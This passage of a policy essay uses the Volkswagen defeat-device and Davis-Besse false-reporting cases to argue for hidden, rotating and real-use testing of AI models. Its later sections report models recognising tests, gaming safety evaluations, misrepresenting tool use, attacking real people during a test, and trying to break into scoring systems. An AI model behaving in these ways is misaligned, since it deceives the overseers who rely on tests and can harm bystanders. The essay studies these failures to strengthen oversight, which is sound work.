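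METR's record is some evidence that an auditor can criticize a developer it depends on for access. It told Anthropic in May that a risk report didn't support its conclusion, and in November that another had probably been too reassuring. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it evidently didn't just confirm what it already believed. These are good signs, but Anthropic welcomed the criticism during this period, or at least tolerated it. They don't show what METR would do if a harsh finding meant losing that access.

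The problem Gyges raises about authority is easier to fix than the friendships. A regulator could assign evaluators to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories, and let them start and continue audits without the developer's permission. The evaluators would then not need the power to punish anyone, if they could send the regulator everything they had seen.

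## Testing products in real use: the Volkswagen case

Anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust without the manufacturer's permission, whereas an auditor can read an AI developer's logs only with the developer's permission. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road and reported in 2014 that two of them, both Volkswagens, polluted far more than they did in the laboratory. Both contained a defeat device, in this case software that recognised the official emissions test and made the car run more cleanly during the test. The government's routine tests never detected the device, and Volkswagen sold cars with it in the United States for more than six years before admitting this in September 2015.

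### How the software recognised a test

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it must show the EPA that the model meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a fixed speed profile that covers 17.77 km in about 31 minutes. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators publish these conditions so that any independent laboratory can run the test fairly. But this means the manufacturer also knows exactly what its car's sensors will register during the test.

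Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the signals that the software used to detect an emissions test: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. During a test, the car runs on rollers and nobody steers it. It also follows a set speed profile, which fixes how far it should have travelled at each second, whereas a driver in traffic soon departs from that profile. The software ran the emission controls at full strength when the signals matched a test and weakened them otherwise.

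Running the emissions controls at full strength had drawbacks that customers would have noticed. Some of the cars had a trap that stores nitrogen oxides for 30 to 300 seconds, and then the engine must briefly burn a richer fuel mixture to clear it. This uses more fuel and produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a legal complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000. Other models inject a urea solution into the exhaust. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, injected less of it on the road so that it could fit a smaller tank, leave more room in the boot and let drivers go longer between services.

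In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted how the device came about. Its engineers took the idea from Audi in 2006. One of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was pure "cycle-beating", meaning it served only to pass the test, and that they could not use it in the United States as it was. In November 2006 a supervisor approved the device anyway and told the staff present, in effect, not to get caught.

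The software sometimes treated ordinary driving as a test. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected the cars had stayed in test mode for too long, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software to start each car in road mode and switch only when it detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, they also added the steering wheel check, which a supervisor authorised in April 2013.

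US law already prohibited all of this. A manufacturer may vary its emission controls, for instance to protect the engine, but must disclose and justify each function that does so. Volkswagen disclosed its emission controls in detail but left out the defeat device. The EPA had no routine test that would have revealed the omission.

### The road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the road study. European researchers had already found that diesel cars exceeded their nitrogen oxide limits by an average of four to seven times on certain routes. The ICCT wanted to know how diesels performed under the stricter American limit. The university's team first proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, but received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

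*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars without naming their makes. The cars were later identified as a Volkswagen Jetta with a nitrogen oxide trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both with urea injection. The team rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner. They found no fault codes in any of them, then used portable equipment to sample the exhaust while driving. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per kilometre, with multiples of the 0.043 g/km standard in brackets.

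| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.61 (14×) | 0.34 (8×) | 0.05 (1.1×) |
| City streets, Los Angeles | 0.99 (23×) | 0.81 (19×) | 0.07 (1.6×) |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.51 (35×) | 0.67 (16×) | 0.41 (10×) |
| City streets, San Diego | 1.48 (34×) | 0.68 (16×) | not tested |
| City streets, San Francisco | not tested | 0.82 (19×) | 0.05 (1.2×) |
| Official test, in the laboratory | 0.022 (0.5×) | 0.016 (0.4×) | not tested |

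The second row is the most striking because its route follows nearly the same Los Angeles streets on which the official test was originally based. The Jetta emitted half the permitted amount in the laboratory test and 23 times the permitted amount on the road. Slower traffic may explain a little of the difference, but the road tests started with a warm engine, which should have made the cars cleaner than in the official test, which includes a cold start.

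The BMW's results showed that the equipment did not give high readings for every car, and that a diesel could evidently stay close to the limit in ordinary traffic. Its average emissions were slightly above the limit on three routes, but on the two of these it drove more than once, the excess was within the variation between runs. The BMW still emitted about ten times the limit in the hills, where it climbed around 1,000 metres with more than 500 kg of people and equipment on board. One bad result on a demanding route is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but the Volkswagens were far over the limit on every route.

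Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less urea to make the supply last longer. They didn't accuse anyone, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

A different test could easily have missed the problem. The team drove the Passat for nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, and its emissions averaged six times the standard. But on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h it met the standard, so it would have passed a road test limited to those conditions. In the laboratory, its emissions on a second official test, which imitates aggressive driving, were about 97% below the standard the team used for comparison. Adding another published laboratory test would probably not have exposed the Passat, although the Jetta exceeded the same standard by 58%.

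The EPA's rules required tests of cars that customers had already driven for at least 50,000 miles. These tests could catch emission controls that wore out early, but they used the same rollers and published cycles as the tests of new cars, so the defeat device could detect them just as easily.

### A year and a half of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The company formed a task force, which in April told a supervisor how much Volkswagen could be fined per car if regulators discovered the device. Supervisors then decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate with regulators. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, worked with the EPA to find the cause of the gap, running its own tests and asking increasingly specific questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed the gap on driving patterns and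 technical issues.

In December the company began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars. The regulators tested recalled cars and found only a limited improvement, according to the EPA's later notice of violation. Volkswagen also told regulators and customers that a software update from around 2014, which some owners received during maintenance, would improve the cars. It did not tell them that the update used the steering wheel to help the defeat device recognise tests more reliably.

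The regulators put very effective pressure on Volkswagen by threatening to withhold the approval it needed to sell its 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for hiding the defeat device at a meeting with the California regulator the next day. At that meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted on 3 September that Volkswagen had used a defeat device, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September.

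The company's larger 3.0-litre engines show that an assurance is worth little without a test. In January 2015 the California regulator refused to approve that year's new 3.0-litre models until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi employees gave a false presentation on 24 March, and the regulator approved the cars the next day. After the September admission, the regulator tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg using what California Air Resources Board (2015) calls "a new screening testing approach" alongside the standard cycles. On 2 November, about six weeks after its first notice, the EPA accused the company of using a defeat device in 3.0-litre cars too. Volkswagen denied it that day. Less than three weeks later, company officials told the agency that the problem affected every 3.0-litre diesel from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel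 Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States. It pleaded guilty to three crimes in March 2017 and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, together about $7,350 per car. Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) also reports an earlier civil settlement of $15 billion with car owners and environmental authorities. The company also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. The prospect of fines had not stopped the supervisors who saw the estimates in 2014.

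### Europe's road test

European officials were working on a better test before the scandal. A working group of the European Commission considered two options, laboratory tests with randomly generated driving cycles and measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. Members of the group supplied most of the European data for a study by the ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and about 6,400 km. The European Union chose the road test, and the new rules, called Real Driving Emissions, became binding for new car models in September 2017.

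The rules limit a car's emissions on the road to the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. For diesel cars the laboratory limit on nitrogen oxides is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 mg/km. It fell to 1.43 for new models in 2020, allowing about 114 mg/km, and to 1.1 in 2023, allowing 88 mg/km.

A small margin is reasonable because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The original factor was much larger than that and in effect gave manufacturers a weaker limit for several years. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to relax the limit in this way. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to bring the case.

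Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests, even with accurate instruments. The Jetta emitted 0.41 g/km on one motorway run and 0.81 g/km on the other, when it met rush-hour traffic and its soot filter was cleaning itself. With results that vary this much, a regulator would struggle to prove a 10% violation but could easily detect a car that emits 20 times the limit. Road tests are therefore better for catching defeat devices than for enforcing a limit precisely.

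Later amendments extended the road test to cars already in use. Manufacturers must test a sample of customers' cars, national authorities check some of the results with their own tests, and accredited independent laboratories may run the same tests. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass with a specially prepared car.

### American tests outside the published cycle

In the United States, the EPA told manufacturers on 25 September 2015 that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reprints the notice. The California regulator announced similar plans in its *Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*. The agencies could now vary the driving cycle and the conditions, but they still used the published test to decide whether a car met the limit.

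This division of labour answers the main objection to unpredictable tests, that it's unfair to expect a manufacturer to pass a test it has never seen. An unusual result in a screening test gives the regulator a reason to demand an explanation and examine the car and its software more closely, but it doesn't have to count as a violation.

The West Virginia researchers also tested five Jeep and Ram diesels made by Fiat Chrysler, on rollers and on the road, as Besch, Chalagalla and Carder describe in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose emission-control software in about 104,000 Jeep and Ram diesels.

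### Lower emissions and the gaming that remains possible

European diesels seem to have become much cleaner. Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have recorded far lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. The laboratory limit for diesel cars had already been 80 mg/km for several years, so a stricter limit can't explain the improvement. The road test probably caused much of it, though it's hard to separate the test's effect from that of better catalysts and public attention after the scandal.

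There is less evidence for the United States. Five years after the Volkswagen case, the ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices and unreported defects among the questions that needed more real-world data.

A road test also has limits that a manufacturer can learn. The European rules specify the range of temperatures and altitudes, the mix of city, country and motorway driving, and a maximum climb of 1,200 metres per 100 km. The hill route near Los Angeles, the only one on which the BMW failed badly, rises about 1,000 metres within 59 km, or at least 1,700 metres per 100 km. It would therefore not count as a valid European test. The ban on defeat devices still applies on such roads, but the routine test would be unlikely to catch a manufacturer that illegally weakened the controls there.

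A defeat device can use a timer instead of recognising rollers, as Contag and colleagues found in the software of the Fiat 500X. A timer can exploit any test of predictable length, including one on the road. But European road tests last between 90 and 120 minutes, and few car journeys are longer, so a manufacturer that waited two hours before weakening the emission controls would gain very little. Making a test resemble normal use therefore helps even if the manufacturer knows its length, because passing then requires the controls to work properly most of the time.

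Investigators can also inspect the software. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software, looking mostly for the Volkswagen device, and found potential defeat devices in 406. Those versions were not a representative sample of cars, so the share doesn't show how common cheating was. The researchers also relied on technical documents that had leaked to car enthusiasts, and they already knew roughly what to look for. Road tests can reveal a suspicious gap between lab and road emissions without such documents or knowledge, but they can't establish its cause.

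### Three rules for designing a test

A test should be hard for the product to recognise. A regulator can publish the limit and the method of measurement while varying the route, the timing and anything else the product could detect. Hiding only one signal would not be enough, because Volkswagen's engineers combined several and added another when recognition proved unreliable. A car could also detect the portable test equipment, which is heavy and attaches to the exhaust pipe. Roadside sensors avoid this problem, but each one measures a car for only a moment. Tests of AI models should also be hard to recognise, because models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

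Someone outside the company must be able to test the product that customers actually use. The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission or a suspicion of fraud, and its study cost a tiny fraction of the eventual penalties. Outside testers should also cover a wide range of conditions and include a competitor's product where they can. If the team had not also tested a BMW, Volkswagen could more plausibly have argued that every diesel behaved this way on the road.

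Finally, a company should have to explain any large gap between its results in tests and in real use before it gets its next approval, and the regulator should test the explanation. When Volkswagen blamed driving patterns, for example, the regulator could have driven the official speed profile on a track with bends that required steering. If driving patterns were the cause, emissions should have been about as low as in the laboratory. In cars whose software checked the steering wheel, emissions would probably have been far higher.

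## Using undisclosed and rotating tests on AI models

Volkswagen's engineers could build a defeat device because they knew the conditions of the official test in advance. AI developers also know most of the tests they report in advance, often down to the individual questions and answers. A regulator can hold back test items, change which indicators it measures, or sample how models behave in real use. Each approach has drawbacks, and AI adds a problem that cars did not, because a model may recognize a test without any instruction from its developer.

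### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report or request and the original code, and it passes if its changes satisfy automated checks that it can't see. Developers made the score a standard part of their launch announcements, and OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its safety framework.

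In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that models had seen some of the answers, because the problems and their solutions were on the public internet, where developers collect training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original solution or specific details for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did so when given only the problem's ID.

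The second reason is that many of the checks were faulty. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These make up 16% of the test. Most of the faulty checks required details that the problem description never mentioned. If no model could solve these problems without having seen the answers, and all the others were sound, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

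The two faults made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter that the description did not name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Near the top of the scale, a better score therefore increasingly meant that a model had seen more of the answers, which could happen without anyone cheating.

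OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to a later OpenAI article, leading models' pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models got better at programming during that time, so the rise isn't evidence of a leak. But a regulator that had tied a threshold to this test would already have needed to start looking for another one.

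### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, avoided the first of these faults by keeping its problems off the internet. The dispute about it concerned OpenAI's access. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about.

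In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training. An OpenAI employee also said publicly that the company had not used the material to guide development of its o1 and o3 models. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check them, and OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access to the material.

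Withholding the solutions gives only partial protection, because a company that has the problems can ask its own mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones. Readers who see "held-out test" should therefore ask who owns the test, who has seen the questions and who has seen the answers. A regulator would do best to own its tests.

### Running a held-out test

A regulator can keep a test's items secret and still publish what the test measures, how it is scored, and a few examples. Experts then write the real items from scratch instead of adapting public material. OpenAI says it used this method for GDPval, its test of professional work, and calls the method resource-intensive. A second group should try to solve the items to catch faulty ones before they count toward a score. The regulator can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers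 can use the string to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them.

Test questions are most likely to leak when the regulator uses them, because testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could keep a copy. ARC Prize deals with this by having more than one hidden test set. For ARC-AGI-2, it tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, accepting that the questions may gradually become known, and reserves a fully private set for contest entries that run without internet access. Government institutes that test with private questions have the same problem. They can rely on the developer's promise to delete the questions, use each question only once, or run the test on sealed hardware, which so far works only for small models.

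A developer can also exploit hidden test items without seeing them by entering many versions of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The regulator should therefore limit the number of attempts and record them all.

The most informative result is the gap between a model's scores on the public and hidden items. A much higher score on the public items suggests that the developer trained the model towards the test, but the hidden items might also be harder. The regulator can check whether they are harder by running both sets on several models released before the public set.

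### Rotating the indicators

A secret test of resistance to attacks in English won't reveal that a developer has neglected every other language. To detect such gaps, a regulator has to rotate the indicators themselves. It might define twelve, covering different languages, types of attack and kinds of misbehaviour by agents, and measure only four for each new model, drawn at random after the developer has sent it a hash of the finished model. A developer that had neglected three of the twelve would have about a 75% chance of at least one being drawn, so it would have good reason to work on all twelve.

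The regulator has to draw the tests at random. If it used a fixed order, developers could prepare for the next four tests, just as some US counties seem to have cut pollution on days when they knew the monitors would run. The regulator also has to control the rotation, because readers usually can't tell whether a developer dropped a test because it was no longer useful or because the result was unflattering.

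New indicators can come from failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and it built new tests from them. A regulator could also build tests from the incident reports it receives, provided developers report incidents honestly.

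### Sampling real use

Both hidden items and rotating indicators require someone to imagine how a model might fail. Sampling real use relies less on imagination. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this before customers get the model, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the steps:

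1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and freeze both the counting method and the prediction.
5. After release, apply the same method to real conversations and publish how accurate the prediction was.

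OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones. The simulation was most useful when a rate changed a lot. The rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them. Predictions based on the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses in its system cards were right in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

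The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between simulated and real tools, which they expect to be able to reduce.

These simulated conversations are also hard for models to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify them, the model labelled 5.1% as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of the items in traditional tests such as SWE-bench.

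The method is poorly suited to finding rare disasters, because OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The main sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and all use of Codex. OpenAI did run a separate simulation using 120,000 coding-agent sessions from its own employees.

For a regulator, the more serious weakness is that OpenAI uses the same AI graders before and after release. If the graders overlook some kind of deception, they will overlook it both times, and the prediction will look accurate. OpenAI also draws the sample and does the counting, so the result is still self-reported. A regulator could choose the sampling dates without telling OpenAI in advance, have an auditor regrade a random part of the sample, and receive the frozen predictions before release.

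Outside auditors can do part of this without the company's logs. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Such estimates would be too inaccurate for enforcing a limit, but auditors could still use them to notice that a developer's figure was ten times too low.

### Models that suspect a test

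A language model can infer that it is being tested from small signs, such as an implausible company or a password left in an obvious place. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported an example in December 2026. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches what its developer intends. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeats the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

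The 96% figure rules out the assumption that a model under test usually takes the situation to be real. It doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently. A very cautious model might also wonder whether it is being tested during real work, in which case wondering would make little difference to the test result.

Anthropic acknowledges that this weakens its conclusions. It says that Mythos 5.2, more often than other recent Claude models, voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In its August risk report, Anthropic had already listed as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". These statements are candid but don't answer cheema's objection, because they leave even the direction of the effect unclear.

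The literature review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had a limited effect on the behaviour of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A 2025 study found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Another study in the review is more worrying for anyone who publishes test methods, because models got safer scores after training on documents that described how evaluations are designed, without ever mentioning a test.

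Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false. A model's suspicions about a test can therefore make a developer's figures look worse as well as better.

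An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, fits this explanation. It used a task that tempts a model to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line may have had such a large effect on Fable 5.2 because it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. peralice calls the work very tentative, and for this comparison chose the line that had been most revealing in earlier experiments.

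*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured. A model may recognise a test, mention that it is being tested, or change its behaviour as a result, but only the last affects its score. A regulator could measure this effect directly by running each task in two versions that differ only in how artificial they look, and requiring developers to report the difference in scores. The regulator would be wise to hide each task's purpose as carefully as the fact that it is a test.

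If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, this is weak evidence that it would behave well otherwise, but bad behaviour should still count against it. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. This seems right, because a model that wrongly thinks it is in a test can do real damage.

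### Protecting the test from the model

Evaluators usually keep a test secret so that the developer can't see it. In July 2026, they got a second reason when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. AISI had a smaller case in a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and no information leaked.

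A regulator should therefore keep the answers and the scoring program on a separate system that the model can't reach, and score the run after it has ended. It should also report any attempts by the model to reach them. Such an attempt is evidence about how the model behaves, whatever its score, and a developer that reported only the score would omit the more important result.

### What secrecy and rotation cost

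Whenever a test changes, its old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. Epoch AI significantly upgraded the software around the models in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark as flawed. If a score rises after such a change, a reader can't tell how much of the rise is due to a better model. To estimate this, testers can run several of the same models on both versions of the test, which costs money but gives a rough conversion between old and new scores.

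Secret tests can also be unfair to the developer, which can't prepare for a requirement it doesn't know about or contest a question it hasn't seen. An AI regulator could follow the American car regulators and treat a bad result on hidden items only as a reason to demand an explanation. Before imposing any penalty, it should show the developer the items the model failed and let the developer challenge them, even though the regulator then can't reuse them.

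Undisclosed tests also make it harder for the public to check the regulator. If nobody else can see the questions, an institute could make them too easy, by mistake or to stay on good terms with a developer, and report reassuring results for years.

Undetected errors are probably the greatest drawback of keeping tests secret. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it, but the later audit, with at least six engineers per problem, found dozens of faults. If a secret test of a dangerous skill had as many, capable models would fail the faulty items and look safer than they are. In the extreme case of AISI's misconfigured test, a model that gave up would have scored zero and looked harmless.

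### A public core with a secret part

A regulator can reduce most of these drawbacks by combining a public core with secret items that it regularly replaces and then publishes. Suppose a test of safeguards has 100 public items, which stay the same for years, and 300 secret ones. Every six months the regulator retires the older half of the secret items, publishes them with their answers, and adds 150 new ones, so each secret item is used for a year. The public core keeps scores comparable over time and lets anyone see what kind of test it is. The regulator can use the secret items to check whether the score on the core is still meaningful.

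The overlap between one half-year and the next also helps the regulator notice leaks.

| Public core | Older secret items | New secret items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The safeguards really work on this kind of attack |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The developer trained towards the public core |
| Good | Good | Poor | The older secret items have leaked, or the new ones are harder |

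The regulator can settle the case in the last row by running an older model on both sets of secret items. If the older model scores about the same on both, the new items aren't harder, and a leak is the better explanation.

Publishing the retired items lets outsiders find faulty questions, and the regulator can then recalculate the scores already reported. The regulator can also publish a hash of the secret set before each round to show that it hasn't replaced awkward items. The main expense is writing 300 good items a year. Another drawback is that a fault could distort results for up to a year before outsiders could notice it.

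Some test items should stay secret even after the regulator stops using them. Publishing a detailed question about making a biological weapon, along with its answer, could help someone make one. The regulator could instead ask outside experts to review these items under strict security and publish how many they judged faulty.

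## Punishing false reports: the Davis-Besse case

Exposing a false report will discourage the next one only if the company is punished for it. Staff of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, recorded that they had cleaned and inspected the top of the reactor when they had done only part of the work, and the company then misled the NRC about it. In 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, which NRC (2006) called the largest fine in the agency's history. The fines, criminal trials and bans in the case took most of a decade.

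The rule that FirstEnergy broke, 10 CFR 50.9, requires everything a licensee tells the NRC, and every record the regulations require it to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A licensee can therefore break the rule by leaving something important out of a true account, or by filing a false record that it never sends to anyone. It can also break the rule by mistake, though intent affects the penalty. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) lists four violations of this rule at Davis-Besse. The NRC fined FirstEnergy for the two it considered wilful but not for the two it considered unintentional.

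### Boric acid on the reactor head

The head of the Davis-Besse reactor was a steel lid about 17 cm thick, with 69 tubes called nozzles passing through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When water leaks from a cracked nozzle, it usually turns to steam and leaves dry acid crystals that do little harm. But if the acid stays liquid, it can corrode as much as 10 cm of steel in a year.

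In April 2000, during a refuelling shutdown, staff found red-brown deposits of boric acid on the reactor vessel head. Some people at the plant knew that the colour was a sign of rusting steel. The next year, a Davis-Besse engineer gave a talk about an earlier case at the plant, in which acid had dissolved the nuts on a valve, and ended it with "May your boric acid always be white!" The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how the cleaning equipment was removed after one day, with deposits still on the head. A manager later said that the schedule had influenced the decision not to finish cleaning.

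The engineer responsible nevertheless signed a log stating that the work had gone ahead "without deviation". Staff closed the problem report by stating that they had removed the deposits and found no damage. The plant's quality auditors then praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head, but they had read only the problem report and had not looked at the head or the videotapes of it. Someone raised a concern about the cleaning with the plant's ombudsman, who apparently never processed it. An inspector who compared the log, the problem report and the audit would have found that they agreed.

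In August 2001, after large cracks appeared in nozzles at another plant, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors, in Bulletin 2001-01, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling at the end of March 2002. In its notice, the NRC compares the company's answers with the company's own files.

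| What FirstEnergy told the NRC in autumn 2001 | What its own records showed |
|---|---|
| The narrow gap above the head "does not impede a qualified visual inspection" | Reports from 1994 and 1996 described limited access to the top of the head |
| Nothing, when asked about obstacles to inspection | Boric acid had blocked access in 1998 and 2000 |
| The 2000 inspection found "some accumulation" of boric acid | Photographs and video showed heavy deposits and signs of corrosion |
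| Staff had inspected the head in 1996 and then cleaned it | They had not inspected every nozzle, and old deposits were still there in 1998 |

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that NRC staff concluded in September 2001 that Davis-Besse met only one of five safety principles. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could not get without shutting the plant down, so it depended heavily on the company's account. The NRC and the company compromised on a shutdown in mid-February 2002. The NRC later wrote that it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

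In March 2002 workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways, because the steel that should have held it was gone. They found a cavity the size of a pineapple that went through the steel to a thin stainless lining, which was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lining could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

### What the indicators showed

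Davis-Besse received only green ratings from the start of the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000 until workers found the cavity. One indicator measures leakage from the reactor's cooling system. It would have turned white at half the plant's permitted rate, which was 0.5 gallons per minute for leaks of unknown origin. Leakage of that kind was between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons per minute in this period. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the cavity was about 0.025 gallons per minute, a twentieth of the threshold.

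None of the nine violations in the NRC's notice concerned the indicator data. As far as anyone knows, the figures were accurate, so a routine data check would have found nothing wrong. The indicator was not sensitive enough to detect a leak that could destroy the reactor head. Comparing the leakage with the plant's own earlier figures would have been more useful, because after staff repaired a faulty valve in 1999, it settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons per minute, roughly three times its level in the mid-1990s.

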